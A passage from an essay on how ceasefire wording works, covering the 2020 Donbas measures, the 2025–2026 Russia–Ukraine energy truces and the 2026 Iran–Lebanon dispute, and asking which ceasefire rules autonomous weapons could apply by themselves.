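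The results were good at first. Within days, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA President concerned over ceasefire violations in Eastern Ukraine* (2020) cited reports of breaches in the Donetsk region. But the OSCE's *Political will can yield concrete results on the ground* (2020) records the chief monitor's statement that, as of 8 October, shelling and small arms had not killed or injured any civilians since 27 July, though mines had. The monitors' annual count of violations fell to roughly 135,000 in 2020, most of them before the measures took effect, and to roughly 94,000 in 2021.

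It is hard to know how much the wording contributed to the improvement. The chief monitor attributed the improvement to political will and said that other parts of the package had yet to be implemented. The front had also barely moved for years, and both forces had a chain of command that could punish a soldier for firing. Lebanon had neither advantage, so comparing the two ceasefires is not a fair test of their wording.

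The measures were losing their effect by October 2021, four months before Russia invaded. After shelling killed a Ukrainian soldier near the village of Hranitne, Ukraine used a Turkish-made Bayraktar drone to destroy a 122 mm howitzer. Its general staff said that the aim was to make the other side cease fire, and that the drone had not crossed the line. The howitzer has a range of about 15 km, so it must have been well inside the area closed to it, and the drone broke the ban on flights. Both sides had therefore broken factual rules, whereas they could have argued indefinitely about who was defending.

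### Truces of 2025 and 2026

The recent truces between Russia and Ukraine have mostly been short, and several have restricted what each side may hit. In March 2025 the Kremlin published a list of facilities that both countries would spare for 30 days, including refineries, pipelines, power stations, substations and dams. Ukraine's foreign ministry later accused Russia of more than 30 violations. RFE/RL's *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets* reports that Trump announced a similar deal in September 2026. But Meduza's *Trump announced an ‘energy ceasefire’ between Russia and Ukraine* (2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Moscow had not agreed to it.

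Ukraine then paused its attacks on refineries for 48 hours in October, while Russian attacks hit 19 Ukrainian regions, according to President Zelensky, as reported by the government-run outlet UNITED24 Media in *Ukraine Holds Fire on Russian Energy Sites for 48 Hours*. Hours after launching another attack on cities and power plants, Moscow said the scope of the truce was unclear (Fornusek (2026), *Moscow says scope of Trump's energy truce unclear after launching new attack*).

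An energy truce bans attacks on energy sites but lets fighting continue elsewhere. Because it restricts only the attacker's choice of target, it avoids the problem of defining defence, and neither side has to ground its interceptors or explain what they are for. If the truce lists protected sites by category, the parties can still disagree about cases such as a factory's own generators or a fuel depot that supplies an army. A list of coordinates would leave much less room for disagreement, and engineers could load it into a strike drone as a set of places to avoid.

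A truce reported in early September would have been closer to a defensive-only rule. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Ordered to Observe a Ceasefire Until September 8* (2026) reports, citing sources, that Ukrainian troops had orders to cease fire from 5 to 8 September and to shoot only in response to Russian actions. The armed forces' press office did not confirm the order. In ForUA's *ЗСУ не підтвердили наказ про режим тиші з 5 до 8 вересня* (2026), an official said a ceasefire "cannot be one-sided or asymmetric" (in translation) because that would endanger soldiers' lives. Jervis thought states feared such one-sided restraint most. The reported order also does not specify which Russian actions justify a response. Soldiers would probably have returned machine-gun fire but disagreed about whether a reconnaissance drone justified shooting.

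The ceasefire that the United States and Iran announced on 8 April 2026 led to a dispute over where it applied. Israel's army said it had "ceased fire in the operation against Iran" but was continuing in Lebanon, where it then claimed to have struck more than 100 targets in ten minutes. Lebanon's health ministry counted 357 dead. A later memorandum between the United States and Iran, announced on 14 June, explicitly named the Lebanese front. Even a drone that executed its instructions perfectly would have needed the covered fronts specified, because an instruction to stop attacking Iran does not rule out attacks on Lebanon.

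### Which rules a machine could follow

Some of these rules depend on purpose and others on facts that a sensor or an observer can establish:

| Rule | What someone has to know | Could a weapon apply it by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| **No "offensive military operations"** | The aim of an attack | No |
| **Self-defence against "planned" attacks** | The enemy's plans | No, only a target list that people compiled |
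| **No forward movement or digging** | Positions on a fixed date | Yes, for its own movements, and partly for the enemy's |
| **No guns of 100 mm or more within 25 km** | Calibre, location and an agreed line | Yes, for its own location |
| **No flights** | Whether an aircraft is in the air | Yes |
| **No strikes on listed sites** | Coordinates | Yes, if it can navigate accurately |
| **Return fire only on orders from the top** | Whether the order has arrived | Yes, as a lock on firing |

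A programmer implementing a ban on offensive operations has to replace "offensive" with something measurable, as the negotiators did in 2020. If the programmer chooses the definition alone, the other side will not know which one the machine is using. The two governments could negotiate the definition instead, but their rule would then depend on measurable facts, and they could write it without the word "offensive".

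The rule about planned attacks is worse, because a machine would appear to obey it. Officers would load the names or locations of people they believed to be planning attacks, the drone would strike only those, and its log would record full compliance. Israel's strikes in Lebanon were mostly deliberate decisions of this kind, so replacing the pilots with software would have made little difference. In Donbas, where local units did much of the shooting, machines that could not fire without an order might have prevented thousands of violations.

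The 2020 procedure for return fire is far too slow for air defence. A Shahed flying at 180 km/h covers 30 km while officers spend ten minutes trying to reach a coordination centre. The procedure would suit strikes on ground targets much better, because a launcher or gun position is often still worth hitting after ten minutes, and a mistaken strike can restart the war. An order for a mixed force could let interceptors immediately attack drones on the interceptors' own side of the line. It could also keep every ground-attack weapon locked until the leadership has tried to contact the other side and then released the weapon. The release would need the same protection against secret changes as the software limits on swarms.

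Rules of fact also have drawbacks, because an army can comply with them and still prepare an attack, and they do not cover weapons that the negotiators did not foresee. An FPV drone has no calibre, so a crew could keep hundreds of them beside the line under the Minsk table. Vague wording can also help the parties reach an agreement. In 2024 Israel would probably have refused a text that allowed it to shoot only at incoming rockets, and Hezbollah would not have accepted one that listed the strikes Israel could make.

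A ceasefire agreement and the orders governments give their autonomous weapons can use different terms. Israel and Lebanon could each keep an undefined right of self-defence, as nearly every state insists on doing, and still agree that an autonomous weapon may fire only at airborne objects on its own side of the Blue Line. A person would have to order any other strike, and a government would have to explain why it was defensive.
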